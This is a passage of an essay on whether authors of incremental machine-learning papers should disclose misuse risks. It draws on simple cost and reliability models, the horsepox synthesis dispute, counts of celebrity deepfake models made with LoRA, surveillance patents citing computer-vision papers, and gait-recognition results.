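Whether authors should tell readers about a harm is a separate question from whether they do wrong by contributing to it. A drug company may be right to sell a medicine that gives one patient in a thousand a rash, but it should still mention the rash on the leaflet. Similarly, if a paper is likely to do ten units of good and one of harm, its authors should probably publish it, but a reader who knows about the harm may be able to reduce it.

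Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, discusses the inefficacy argument, according to which you have no *outcome-related* reason to refrain from an act that makes no difference to the outcome. Other reasons may still apply. Authors who are asked about misuse have a reason to answer honestly, and that reason is just as strong when their contribution is small.

Nefsky discusses an example from Christopher Kutz that helps separate fault from what people owe afterwards. Two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. Kutz says the friend who fetched the drinks has done nothing wrong but still owes the gardener some response, such as an apology or help with the cost, because it was their picnic. Nefsky doubts that this sort of connection can show that an act was wrong. That doubt doesn't matter here,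 because authors can owe readers an explanation even if they were right to publish.

The comparison is loose, though. Kutz has in mind people who intend to do their part in something together, while researchers in the same field may share little more than a topic, and none of them intends to commit fraud. An ordinary reason for disclosure seems stronger to me. The authors know how the method works and where earlier ones failed, and many of their readers do not.

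A warning can also prevent more harm than the paper itself causes. In the threshold example, one paper causes one unit of harm in expectation, but its authors may know something that applies to all 20 units. If their warning has a 1 in 50 chance of leading someone to prevent all 20, it prevents 0.4 units in expectation and takes only a few sentences to write. These numbers are invented, and the true value could be close to zero. If ten earlier papers have already described the same danger clearly, an eleventh description may add nothing.

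### How small is too small to report?

The best objection to all this is that duties to disclose normally have a lower limit. Company accounts leave out trivial sums, and a medicine leaflet that listed every conceivable side effect would make the serious ones hard to find. Accountants and lawyers call information *material* if it could affect what a reasonable reader decides. On this view, authors may leave out a misuse risk that is too small to affect anybody's decision.

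I think there must be some level of misuse risk below which authors may say nothing. Otherwise, they would have to report that their image software could save a forger a few seconds. But an author's impression that the risk is small would not be enough to show that it falls below that level.

A limit below which authors may say nothing would first need a rule for which risks to add together. Auditors combine small errors before deciding whether they matter, because many small errors can make a large one. If each paper were judged alone, every paper in a field could fall below the limit even if their combined risk were large. The limit would also have to account for both the severity and the likelihood of harm, or it would excuse engineers who ignore one-in-a-million catastrophes.

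It would also have to say whose decisions count. A bank that identifies customers by their voices might care a great deal that a voice copier now needs less audio, while a reviewer might not, since this doesn't affect whether the results are correct.

Finally, even if authors may leave out risks below some limit, they still have to find out whether a risk is that small, just as an accountant has to know roughly how large a debt is before calling it immaterial. They would have to think about who might misuse the method and what is stopping those people now. Reporting the answer then takes only a sentence or two, so the limit would save authors little work.

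Machine learning conferences have rough thresholds for when a paper should discuss misuse, but these depend mostly on how closely the paper is connected to harm. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML specifies how little harm a closely connected paper must add before it may leave out misuse. Authors who leave it out because their contribution is small are therefore setting the threshold themselves, and they have an interest in setting it high.

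### Taking credit for small gains

Authors seldom limit benefits in this way. Biggs and colleagues counted benefits more generously than harms, and so did Sahin and colleagues. None of the audits of ethics statements counted how often authors do this, so it is hard to say whether these papers are typical.

Parfit's way of measuring benefits and harms would not let authors discount the harm and keep the credit. On his view, an act benefits people only if they end up better off than they would otherwise have been, and harms them only if they end up worse off. If a rival would have published the same method the next day, the authors can take almost no credit for its good uses either. Scientists do give credit differently, since the first group to publish may get most of the citations even if another was a month behind. But if the rival doesn't reduce the authors' credit, it is odd to mention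 the rival only to reduce their blame.

One defence is that the authors intend the good uses, whereas misuse requires somebody else to choose to do harm. This is a fair point about blame, since most of the blame for a fraud belongs to the fraudster. It is a weaker argument against disclosure, because authors can warn about misuse without admitting fault.

Another defence is that an improvement may help honest users more than misusers. This could justify treating benefits and harms differently, but it depends on the improvement. A voice that stays natural through an hour's conversation may matter a great deal to a patient who wants to keep sounding like herself, and very little to a scammer who needs thirty seconds on a bad line. The ten-second copier could easily help the scammer more, because he has to use whatever recordings are online, while a patient who can still speak can usually record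 five minutes.

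## How can a small improvement make misuse easier?

A small improvement can make misuse easier even if the misuse was already possible. A scammer who wants to copy a voice cares what the software costs, how often it fails and whether he would need to hire a programmer. Authors who say that an improvement adds no misuse risk are considering only whether misuse is possible.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, distinguish whether an AI system can serve a harmful purpose at all from how well it does so and whether anyone uses it that way. The "no new capability" argument addresses only the first question. Goldstein and Sastry think a system's performance helps show how likely people are to misuse it. Their measures of performance include quality, robustness, cost-effectiveness and improvement over other methods, much the same qualities that researchers advertise in incremental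 papers.

Simple formulas with invented numbers can illustrate how much a small improvement might matter, but a paper's real effect could be much larger or smaller.

### Lower cost

Suppose that the number of people able to pay for some kind of misuse depends on its cost, *c*, like this:

number able to pay = k × c^(−1.5)

Here *k* is a constant that cancels out when we compare two costs. Economists use similar curves to describe how many people are very rich. If a paper cuts the cost by 20%, the pool grows by a factor of 0.8^(−1.5), or about 1.4, which is an increase of about 40%.

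How much the pool grows depends heavily on the exponent. The same saving would enlarge it by only 12% with an exponent of −0.5, but would nearly double it with −3. The formula gives the number of people who could afford to commit fraud, most of whom have no wish to.

A lower cost can increase misuse even if it attracts nobody new. If each scam call becomes 20% cheaper, a scammer with a fixed budget can make 25% more of them.

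### Higher reliability

Many kinds of misuse involve a long series of steps. A program that breaks into computer systems might have to complete 20 steps, and one mistake could ruin the attempt. If it completes each step 90% of the time, it completes all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Raising the success rate per step to 95% raises the overall rate to about 36%. The attacker then needs about three attempts for each success instead of eight.

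Researchers who measured only single steps would report a gain of five percentage points, and the authors might honestly think of it as small.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody can correct them. If the attacker notices each failure and can retry that step once, the older program succeeds 82% of the time, and the improvement raises this to 95%. Reliability therefore matters most when mistakes are hard to notice or when a failed step alerts the victim.

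### Many small improvements

Suppose that 100 successive papers each cut the cost of a method by 5%. Together they reduce it to 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of the original. A method that cost $10,000 would then cost about $59.

Under the cost formula, every 5% cut enlarges the pool of people who can afford the method by 8%, whatever the starting price. If 100 people could afford it at first, the first of these papers adds 8 people and the hundredth adds about 16,000. Yet the hundredth paper's contribution seems the easiest to call trivial, because it saves only about $3, compared with $500 for the first.

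A real pool would stop following the formula before that point, because it would run out of people interested in the method. Savings also don't always multiply. If two papers remove the same inefficiency in different ways, using both saves no more than using one. If only half of the 100 improvements worked together, the cost would fall 13-fold.

### Less skill

Often, only people who know the field can get research code to work. Writing an installation guide or turning the program into an app doesn't improve the method itself, but it lets many more people use it.

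Suppose 2,000 people can get the original code to run, 200,000 can follow the guide and 20 million can use the app. If one person in 10,000 would misuse the method, the expected number of misusers rises from 0.2 to 20 and then to 2,000. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of the guide, because a determined criminal can learn to run the code or pay somebody who knows how. The rate of misuse may also differ between groups, since experts usually have careers to lose.

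A tool can reduce the skill needed for misuse even if its results are worse than an expert's. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) noted that language models made malicious software much easier to create, though the software people made with them at the time was often unsophisticated. Someone comparing only the best available attacks would have seen no change. Deepfake tools also became easier to use as they moved from research code to apps.

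### Proof that something works

A paper can also help misusers by showing that an approach is worth trying. Imagine a criminal group that could spend $20,000 developing a new fraud, which would bring in $100,000 if it worked. The group puts the chance of success at 10%, so it expects to lose $10,000 on average and doesn't try. Then a paper reports that the underlying method works well, and the group raises its estimate to 50%. It now expects to gain $30,000 on average, even if the paper's code is private.

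The first demonstration that something is possible usually helps criminals more than later ones do. Once a working voice copier is on the internet, criminals learn very little from another paper showing that voices can be copied. An incremental paper can still remove doubt about a particular limit, such as whether ten seconds of speech is enough to copy a voice.

### Wider access and better performance at once

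An efficiency gain can improve performance as well as make existing capabilities cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models an AI system's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on training compute. Better chips and algorithms raise performance at every level of spending.

According to Pilz and colleagues, this has two effects. More people can afford any given level of performance (the *access effect*), and each developer gets better performance for the same money (the *performance effect*). Their model builds on *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which described the same two effects for methods that need less data. The ten-second voice copier may have both effects if it also makes better copies of people with plenty of recorded speech.

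Suppose a dangerous capability would cost $1 billion to train today, and training efficiency improves tenfold every few years. A laboratory that spends $100 million per model reaches the capability after one tenfold improvement. A company that spends $1 million reaches it after three, and a hobbyist with $1,000 after six. By then, the laboratory can train a model with 100,000 times as much computing power as the hobbyist can, using equally efficient methods.

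The performance effect is a problem for the "no new capability" argument. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance tends to rise smoothly, while capabilities can appear quite abruptly once performance is high enough. A method that only makes training cheaper could therefore help the largest developers reach a new capability while spreading older ones to everybody else. The method itself would do nothing new, but someone could use it to train a model that does.

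In this model, large developers usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could use their lead to prepare defences, such as tools that find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. How much this helps depends on how long the lead lasts, and every published efficiency gain that smaller developers can use lets them reach the same capabilities sooner.

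In its simplest form, the model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from each improvement and that people use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Large developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep many of their improvements secret, which widens their lead. But when a developer releases an open-weight model, others can avoid the cost of training. A paper that makes training cheaper is then less useful to someone planning misuse than one that makes the released model cheaper to run or adapt.

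### When an improvement makes no difference

Sometimes a different barrier holds misusers back. Anderljung and Hazell point out that misuse often requires things AI cannot supply. Someone who uses AI to design a poison still has to produce and distribute it, and a propagandist with unlimited text still needs social media accounts that look authentic.

Under the cost formula, if voice copying is the scammer's only expense, making it 20% cheaper enlarges the pool of people who can afford the scam by 40%. If it accounts for only 5% of the scammer's costs and the rest goes on phone lists, callers and bank accounts, the scam becomes 1% cheaper and the pool grows by about 1.5%. Authors who know that something else is the main barrier therefore have a good reason to expect little added misuse, at least until that barrier falls too.

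A small improvement may also help nobody, because nobody is close enough to the threshold. A program that completes each of 20 steps half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising its success rate per step to 55% makes it nearly seven times as likely to succeed, but it still fails more than 150,000 times for every success. Similarly, cutting the price of an attack from $10 million to $8 million adds no attackers if governments can already afford it and no criminal group has more than $1 million. That cut could still matter if several more like it follow.

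Misusers may also be satisfied with the tools they have. Pilz and colleagues describe *performance ceilings*, beyond which better performance has little practical use. Their example is a voice-controlled application that recognises a fixed set of commands and gains nothing from understanding rarer words. A scammer on a bad phone line may have no use for a more natural voice. In their model, however, a ceiling reduces only the benefit of better performance, and lower costs still bring in people who could not afford the older tool.

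### When defenders gain more

The people trying to prevent misuse can often use the same improvement. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when attackers and defenders both become more capable. One of their examples is a tool that finds security flaws in software. An attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found, because the defender will fix the others.

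In their simple model, a program has N flaws. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds D, then:

expected flaws known only to the attacker = A × (N − D)/N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 10 of them at random. The attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. A better tool that lets each side find 20 raises this to 16, so the attacker gains. But if each side already finds 40, doubling that to 80 lowers the attacker's expected number of usable flaws from 24 to 16. The better tool helps the attacker when the two sides mostly find different flaws, but not when it lets the defender find most of the flaws the attacker could use.

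Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to help attackers first and defenders later in a range of conflicts. They assume, among other simplifications, that nobody adds new flaws to the program in the meantime. If automated tools tend to lead both sides to the same flaws, this overlap favours the defender from the start. But the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, in which case finding and fixing flaws does little to stop them.

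The pattern also has exceptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defence may favour the attacker at every scale. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, an average of two missiles in ten get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, the average rises to twenty.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list three ways technology can shift the balance between attack and defence, and not all of them require a new capability. Technology can create a new form of conflict, change how an existing form works, or give both sides more of what they already have. They say that scholars have paid less attention to the third, and they expect its effects to become harder to ignore as software takes over more of the work.

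Voice fraud is less favourable to defenders than software security. A company can run a flaw-finding program on its own software, but an elderly person who gets a scam call can't use a voice-cloning tool to protect himself. Banks could use one to test their checks or train detectors, but they would have to do so before scammers started using it.

### What would researchers need to measure?

The table shows what evidence could replace the invented numbers.

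| Assumption | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The pool grows as cost^(−1.5) | prices and sales on criminal markets; budgets described in court records |
| A task has 20 independent steps | logs of whole attempts, including mistakes that users noticed and corrected |
| Each paper cuts the cost by 5%, and the savings multiply | repeated measurements of the cost of the same result, with improvements tested together |
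| One user in 10,000 misuses an app | confirmed cases of misuse, compared with the number of users |
| Attackers and defenders gain equally | adoption by each side, and how often they find the same flaws |

Authors could collect some of this information, because they already measure their method's cost and reliability. User trials can show how much a tool helps people without expert skills. Information about misusers is much harder to get. Goldstein and Sastry suggest monitoring by companies, investigations by journalists and databases of past incidents. They warn, however, that people who misuse AI try to hide it, so the observed cases are not representative.

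Without such evidence, nobody can say whether a 20% saving creates 40% more potential misusers or none. This uncertainty counts equally against alarming forecasts and confident claims that an improvement adds no risk.

### The horsepox paper

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2018, after David Evans of the University of Alberta and colleagues published a paper describing how they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a worldwide campaign eradicated it. Critics feared that the paper would help somebody bring it back.

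Evans answered that "we haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field", according to CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*. The publisher had asked a committee to review the risks. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) quotes the committee's finding that the study used known methods and gave no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". The committee unanimously agreed that the benefits, especially for vaccine development, outweighed the risks.

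Pandora Report calls this finding misleading because the researchers overcame several obstacles that earlier work on other viruses had not. It also objects to the word "specifically". Evans himself had told the World Health Organization that the work was a stark demonstration that the same could be done with smallpox.

Later that year, *PLOS Pathogens* published four opinion pieces on the dispute, with an introduction by Coyne (2018), *Horsepox*. In one of them, *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) argue that the world has many talented scientists who don't need a blueprint. They add that the work is still difficult and takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. On their account, a blueprint doesn't change who can do the work.

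That defence overlooks people who might manage most of the work but get stuck somewhere. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the horsepox synthesis paper would be useful to a group determined to make smallpox, because it reduces uncertainty and addresses barriers they would face. Inglesby quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist, who said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. Other virologists did not consider it a major technical advance. Inglesby replies that even if they are right, it was unwise to publish the full details in one place.

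The biosecurity researchers DiEuliis and Gronvall were less worried. In an erratum to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2018), they write that because much of the information was already public, the horsepox synthesis paper "may only provide additional instructive capability to experienced actors". In Nautilus' *The case for more pox research*, they say it would not substantially raise the risks, particularly from inexperienced people. Their defence only partly matches Evans's, because Evans thought experienced scientists needed no help, whereas DiEuliis and Gronvall thought they were the only people the paper might help. Presumably very few experienced scientists would want to recreate smallpox, but a single success could be catastrophic.

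The two sides also disagreed about the value of showing that something is possible. Evans said that nobody in the field was surprised and that he had been warning the World Health Organization for years. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, he wanted to prove the point. But if officials needed proof, some would-be misusers may have needed it too. Inglesby rejects proving the point as a justification for the experiment, since it would allow scientists to create a new risk to show that it exists.

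Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, accepts that experts already knew such viruses were within reach, but says most people would not have made the connection until news articles about horsepox explained it. Esvelt calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, and argues that even repeating public information can add to the danger by making it easier to find.

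The demonstration also seems to have helped defenders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how the US government and companies that make synthetic DNA began considering stronger checks on orders after the demonstration was published.

The comparison with machine learning has limits, because most incremental papers carry no risk on the scale of smallpox. But Evans and his colleagues addressed misuse despite the claim that their methods were well known. In their conclusion, they called the work "clearly an example of dual-use research" and warned of its implications for public health and biosecurity.

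## What did incremental work change in deepfakes and surveillance?

Image research offers better evidence than the horsepox case about what follows incremental work, because much of the resulting software is public and researchers can count it. They still cannot observe what would have happened without a particular paper, so any estimate of its effect is partly guesswork.

### Cheaper ways to fake a particular person

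Long before machine learning, anyone skilled with photo-editing software could put a stranger's face on a naked body. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that in December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of fake nude images of famous women with a program that swapped faces automatically. Early face-swap programs required a lot of expertise and gave uneven results. They automated what people could already do by hand with still pictures, but they came closer to a new capability with video, because a convincing fake video had previously taken a large production team.

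Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 as an open-weight model, could draw a new scene from a written description. Most people would call that a new capability, and later developments depended on it. But an image generator can draw a good likeness only of people who appear often in its training images, which rules out nearly everybody.

Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a small set of examples, removes this limit. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) explain in *Deepfakes on Demand* that fine-tuning image generators used to be expensive and hard to control. Two methods made it much easier. DreamBooth (2022) teaches a generator to draw a particular subject, such as somebody's dog, from a handful of photographs. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (2021), reduces the computing power and memory that fine-tuning needs.

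LoRA reduces the work of fine-tuning by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. If one part of a model is a 1,000 by 1,000 table of numbers, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all one million. LoRA might instead train a 1,000 by 4 table and a 4 by 1,000 table, multiply them together and add the result to the original. These two tables contain only 8,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

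LoRA and DreamBooth are both incremental, since people could already fine-tune models. LoRA was developed for language models, and it would have taken unusual foresight to predict that people would use it to make fake photographs of real women. It resembles the generic algorithms whose misuse NeurIPS does not require papers to discuss. DreamBooth's misuse was much easier to foresee, because a method that can learn to draw one particular dog can probably learn to draw one particular person.

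### Counting deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a website where people share image models, for every model tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Almost all were for making realistic pictures of identifiable people, and 80% were tagged "LoRA". Some makers said they needed only 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

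The researchers also checked about 15,000 of the more popular variants of two image generators, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, on Civitai and a second site. About 2,100 of these variants were for making deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. They found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

How people used the models is harder to measure, because Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can count the pictures users make on their own computers. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so model makers had a reason to avoid such tags.

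Many of the targets were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,100 models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Like the ten-second voice copier, fine-tuning made it possible to imitate people whom the earlier tool could not.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that efficient fine-tuning was probably the main reason for the rise in deepfake models. The 80% figure offers some support, but it shows only which method people chose when LoRA was available. Without LoRA, some of them would have used a slower or more expensive method, so LoRA presumably accounts for some but not all of the 27,549 models that carried its tag. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded "Celebrity" models, 1,397 uploaded only one, and they seem the least likely to have accepted the extra time or expense. The most prolific user, who uploaded 975, might well have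 used another method.

The timing also suggests that LoRA was not the whole explanation. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and LoRA was already about three years old by then. Among the variants the researchers checked on Civitai, 35% of those based on Flux were for deepfakes, compared with 11% of those based on Stable Diffusion.

Some of the growth in uploads may reflect the growth of the website. But the share of new Flux add-ons that targeted real people also rose, reaching 44% in December 2024, and the website's growth alone would not raise that share.

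Flux was also an incremental improvement, since it did much the same thing as Stable Diffusion but produced better pictures. Flux and LoRA made each other more useful to deepfake makers, who could use LoRA to adapt the better model with little compute. It therefore makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the harm. Either group of developers could have correctly pointed out that deepfakes already existed.

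### Apps, chatbots and the law

People who find even LoRA too difficult can use a "nudifier" app. The user uploads one photograph of a person, perhaps from a school yearbook, and receives a fake nude within minutes. Ding and colleagues describe a multimillion-dollar business in such apps. An early example, DeepNude, appeared in 2019. It could not make fake nudes of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

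In December 2025, users of the social network X made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, the network's built-in chatbot. They did not have to install or train anything, and Grok posted the images in the comments. Grok's image model is closed, so users cannot download it and the company that runs it can filter what it produces. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its filters.

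It is hard to say what would have happened without LoRA, because people with no technical skill could still have made fake nudes with DeepNude in 2019 or Grok in 2025. LoRA probably made convincing, reusable likenesses of particular people common several years earlier than they would otherwise have been, which matters to the people in the pictures.

Research was only one cause of the harm from sexual deepfakes. The apps that make them depend on image models that came out of research, but businesses chose to build a simple interface, advertise it and charge for it. Ding and colleagues list eleven kinds of technology that help people make, spread or profit from sexual deepfakes, including app stores, search engines and payment processors. Some of these could limit the harm without any change in what researchers publish.

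Figures on victims show how widespread sexual deepfakes are but don't identify the tools responsible. Hawkins and colleagues cite a report that the number of sexually explicit deepfake images rose by 87% from 2022 to 2023. They also cite a finding that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many students may have heard of the same incident, so 15% is not the share who were victims. Ding and colleagues report that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a civil society group, found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

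Lawmakers have begun to respond to intimate deepfakes. The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires the removal of reported intimate images, and Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes. Several of these laws make it a crime to create such images but do not clearly define the creator, who could be the person who uploaded the photograph, the owner of the app or the developer of the underlying model. British law at first banned sharing deepfakes but not making them, and Hawkins and colleagues noted in 2025 that the government planned to criminalise making sexually explicit ones.

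A serious risk of prosecution would deter people even as the software improved, but it would do less to stop those who make images in private and never share them.

### What deepfake developers said about their own work

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people who built, supported or used a free face-swapping program. The project started from code posted by an anonymous Reddit user, which the project's leaders later rewrote. The leaders publicly opposed non-consensual pornography and banned people who asked for help making it.

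Many of the interviewees thought deepfakes were inevitable. Since the original code had spread widely and rival programs existed, they thought abandoning their own program would at most delay deepfakes. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. A project leader discussed the likelihood that somebody had used the program to try to influence an election, and said that person would otherwise have used another app.

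Some evidence supports their view. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to a website devoted to deepfake pornography, according to Ding and colleagues. The interviewees also knew of a rival project whose page linked to a pornographic site for technical support. One leader feared that if their own project added a pornography filter, users would copy the code, remove the filter and gather somewhere without ethical rules. If so, holding back could have made matters slightly worse.

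But some interviewees said that the difficulty of making deepfakes was a safeguard. One speculated that the developers had kept the program hard to use to weed out people with bad intentions and little technical knowledge. Another said that most people who want to make abusive pornography don't care how the program works and "just want the end result". This interviewee thought that technical restrictions would deter many of them, but not those who are very good programmers.

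These beliefs are hard to reconcile with the idea that the project made no difference. If difficulty stops some people, a program that reduces it will enable some of them. The project did aim to reduce it, with one developer wanting to make machine learning "as accessible as possible for people". The leaders were also working to make the results more realistic.

High hardware costs were only a temporary safeguard, at least for still images. One user told Widder and colleagues that convincing high-resolution deepfakes needed expensive hardware and would not get cheaper for some time. By the end of 2024, home computers were enough to make the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

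The developers had better information about misuse than most paper authors have. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, and said he tried not to read those details because he needed the reports to fix the software. He could not have prevented such use completely, but he acknowledged that he could have banned those users.

Eleven interviews cannot show how common these views are. Widder and colleagues chose the project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other deepfake developers may think less about misuse. Misusers did not take part, so the interviews show only what developers believed about them.

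### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Surveillance is harder to study than deepfakes because the companies and agencies involved often keep their methods secret, but patents provide some evidence. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025, and its press release, Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), gives the same totals.

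Surveillance patents cited half of the 1990s papers that had any patent citation, and 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers they cited rose more than fivefold between the two decades. Much of this increase came from growth in patenting overall, since the number of papers with any patent citation rose from 664 to 2,327, or about 3.5-fold. The rest came from the rise in the surveillance share.

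These figures depend on a broad definition of a surveillance patent. Kalluri and colleagues counted any patent that contained at least one word from a list that includes "surveillance" and "criminal", but also "hand", "office", "street" and "friend". Taken literally, this rule would count a microscope patent that included the phrase "on the other hand". They checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often refers to computer memory. But ten patents per word is a small sample, and longer patents are more likely to contain a listed word by chance.

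The researchers also define surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. The definition could cover a system that stops a driverless car from hitting pedestrians, so the study does not measure misuse.

Their close reading of a smaller sample is more convincing than their word list. They read 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them, and found that 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents extracted data about human bodies or body parts. Only 1% of each dealt exclusively with things other than people. Some papers mentioned only "objects" but included people among them. Computer vision researchers whose methods are cited in patents are therefore often working on ways to observe people.

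Manual checks suggested that more than 99% of the links between papers and patents were correct and that the linking method found 78% of those that exist. But a citation shows only that somebody connected the invention with the paper, perhaps to explain how the invention differs from earlier work. It does not prove that the inventors needed the paper, that anyone built the invention or that it harmed anybody. Patent citations can also miss uses of research, since a police force could use a published method without anyone filing a patent.

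The study matters to the "no new capability" argument mainly because it shows that research commonly leads to surveillance. This is true of technical topics such as background subtraction, which separates moving things from a still scene, as well as face recognition. Authors in these areas would need a good reason to say that nobody will use their work to watch people.

The study does not show how much any single paper added, because Kalluri and colleagues did not separate incremental papers from more original ones or examine whether the inventors could have managed without a particular paper. If a patent cites ten similar methods for detecting people, removing one might change nothing, even if removing all ten would make the invention impossible.

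### Can body shape and pose identify someone?

Biggs and colleagues ruled out identification because, they wrote, body shape and pose are "insufficient for unique identification". Research on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, can be used to test this claim. Gait recognition suits surveillance because it works at a distance and without the person's cooperation.

For *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Dense 3D Representations and A Benchmark*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) collected video from 39 cameras in a large supermarket. Their dataset, Gait3D, contains more than 25,000 clips of 4,000 people. They used a program called ROMP to reconstruct a three-dimensional body from each frame, described by 72 numbers for pose and 10 for shape. These numbers control SMPL, a standard body model that Biggs and colleagues also used.

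In the test, a recognition program received one clip of each of 1,000 people and had to find another clip of the same person among 5,369. A random choice would be correct about 0.1% of the time. The table shows how often the program's first choice was correct.

| What the recognition program used | First choice correct |
|---|---|
| 3D skeleton (PoseGait) | 0.24% |
| 2D skeleton (GaitGraph) | 6.25% |
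| Silhouettes | 47.7% |
| Silhouettes and recovered 3D bodies | 53.2% |

Adding the recovered body shapes and poses to the silhouettes identified 55 more people out of 1,000, or 34 more with smaller images. Shape and pose therefore seemed to carry some information about identity, but most of the accuracy came from the silhouettes, and programs that used only the positions of a few joints did badly. Other researchers later found that adding shape and pose did not consistently help once the program for reading silhouettes was good enough. If the evidence had stopped there, the claim that shape and pose cannot identify people would have looked roughly right.

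Later work on gait recognition is much harder to reconcile with the "no new capability" argument. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recognises people from pose alone, without silhouettes or measurements of body shape. A separate program converts each frame of an ordinary video into 184 numbers, 76 for the pose of the body and 108 for the hands, and the recognition program analyses how these numbers change as the person walks. On two standard tests, *MHRGait* had the best overall results among the methods compared that use body models. Adding pose to silhouette-based programs also made them more accurate. *DPAGait* (2026) likewise reports that recovered 3D bodies help its system learn movements that distinguish one person from another.

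Anyone could run the program on every frame of a video, and Biggs and colleagues wrote that their method helps machines understand poses "in images and videos". This weakens one possible defense of the 2020 claim, which is that the program processes a single photograph and one pose probably reveals little about who somebody is.

A defence based on the word "unique" is stronger. A program that picks the right person out of 1,000 about half the time could not reliably pick one person out of a city, but it could still help someone who already has a shortlist, or who knows roughly where and when the target was walking. Misuse is therefore possible even if the program cannot identify people uniquely.

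Biggs and colleagues could have found reasons for doubt in 2020. Researchers had been working on gait recognition for more than two decades, and Zheng and colleagues cite several earlier attempts to use three-dimensional bodies or poses for it, including a 2011 paper with "3d gait biometrics" in its title. A short search might have led Biggs and colleagues to write that their program does not identify people by itself but that others might use its output to do so.

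Even so, there is no sign that the 2020 paper made gait recognition easier. Zheng and colleagues recovered bodies with ROMP, and Duan and colleagues used a newer program called SAM 3D Body. Both groups could probably have done the same work without the 2020 paper. Its claim that its own contribution was unlikely to facilitate misuse may therefore have been right, although one of the main reasons it gave was poor. But later programs may have borrowed its ideas for handling bodies hidden from view, which would be useful in a crowded supermarket.

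The combined effect of many such papers is clearer. The 2011 paper used a complex system of several cameras to capture three-dimensional bodies, which limited its use outside the laboratory. By 2026, one ordinary camera was enough. Duan and colleagues credit a series of programs with making body recovery practical in everyday footage. For most of these programs, the researchers could have said that they were only improving on the one before.

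Zheng and colleagues also improved on existing methods, but they did discuss misuse. In a single paragraph on possible negative effects, they warned that accurate gait recognition could threaten privacy and security in cities with many cameras. They also withheld the original video and offered the dataset only to researchers who applied and accepted a strict licence.

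## What do cost measurements and user trials show for language models?

Researchers had to infer the effect of cheaper deepfake methods from counts of uploaded models. For language models, they have estimated how fast costs fall and run controlled trials of how much a model helps people without expert skills. Most of this work covers whole models, or years of progress by a whole field, so applying it to a single paper takes some care.

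### How fast have costs fallen?

A developer pays to train a language model, and its users pay to run it. The running cost matters more to most misusers, but cheaper training helps them indirectly because more developers can afford to release capable models.

The best-known estimate for training comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho's team collected results for 231 language models and fitted a statistical model relating performance to training compute and time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year and about a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

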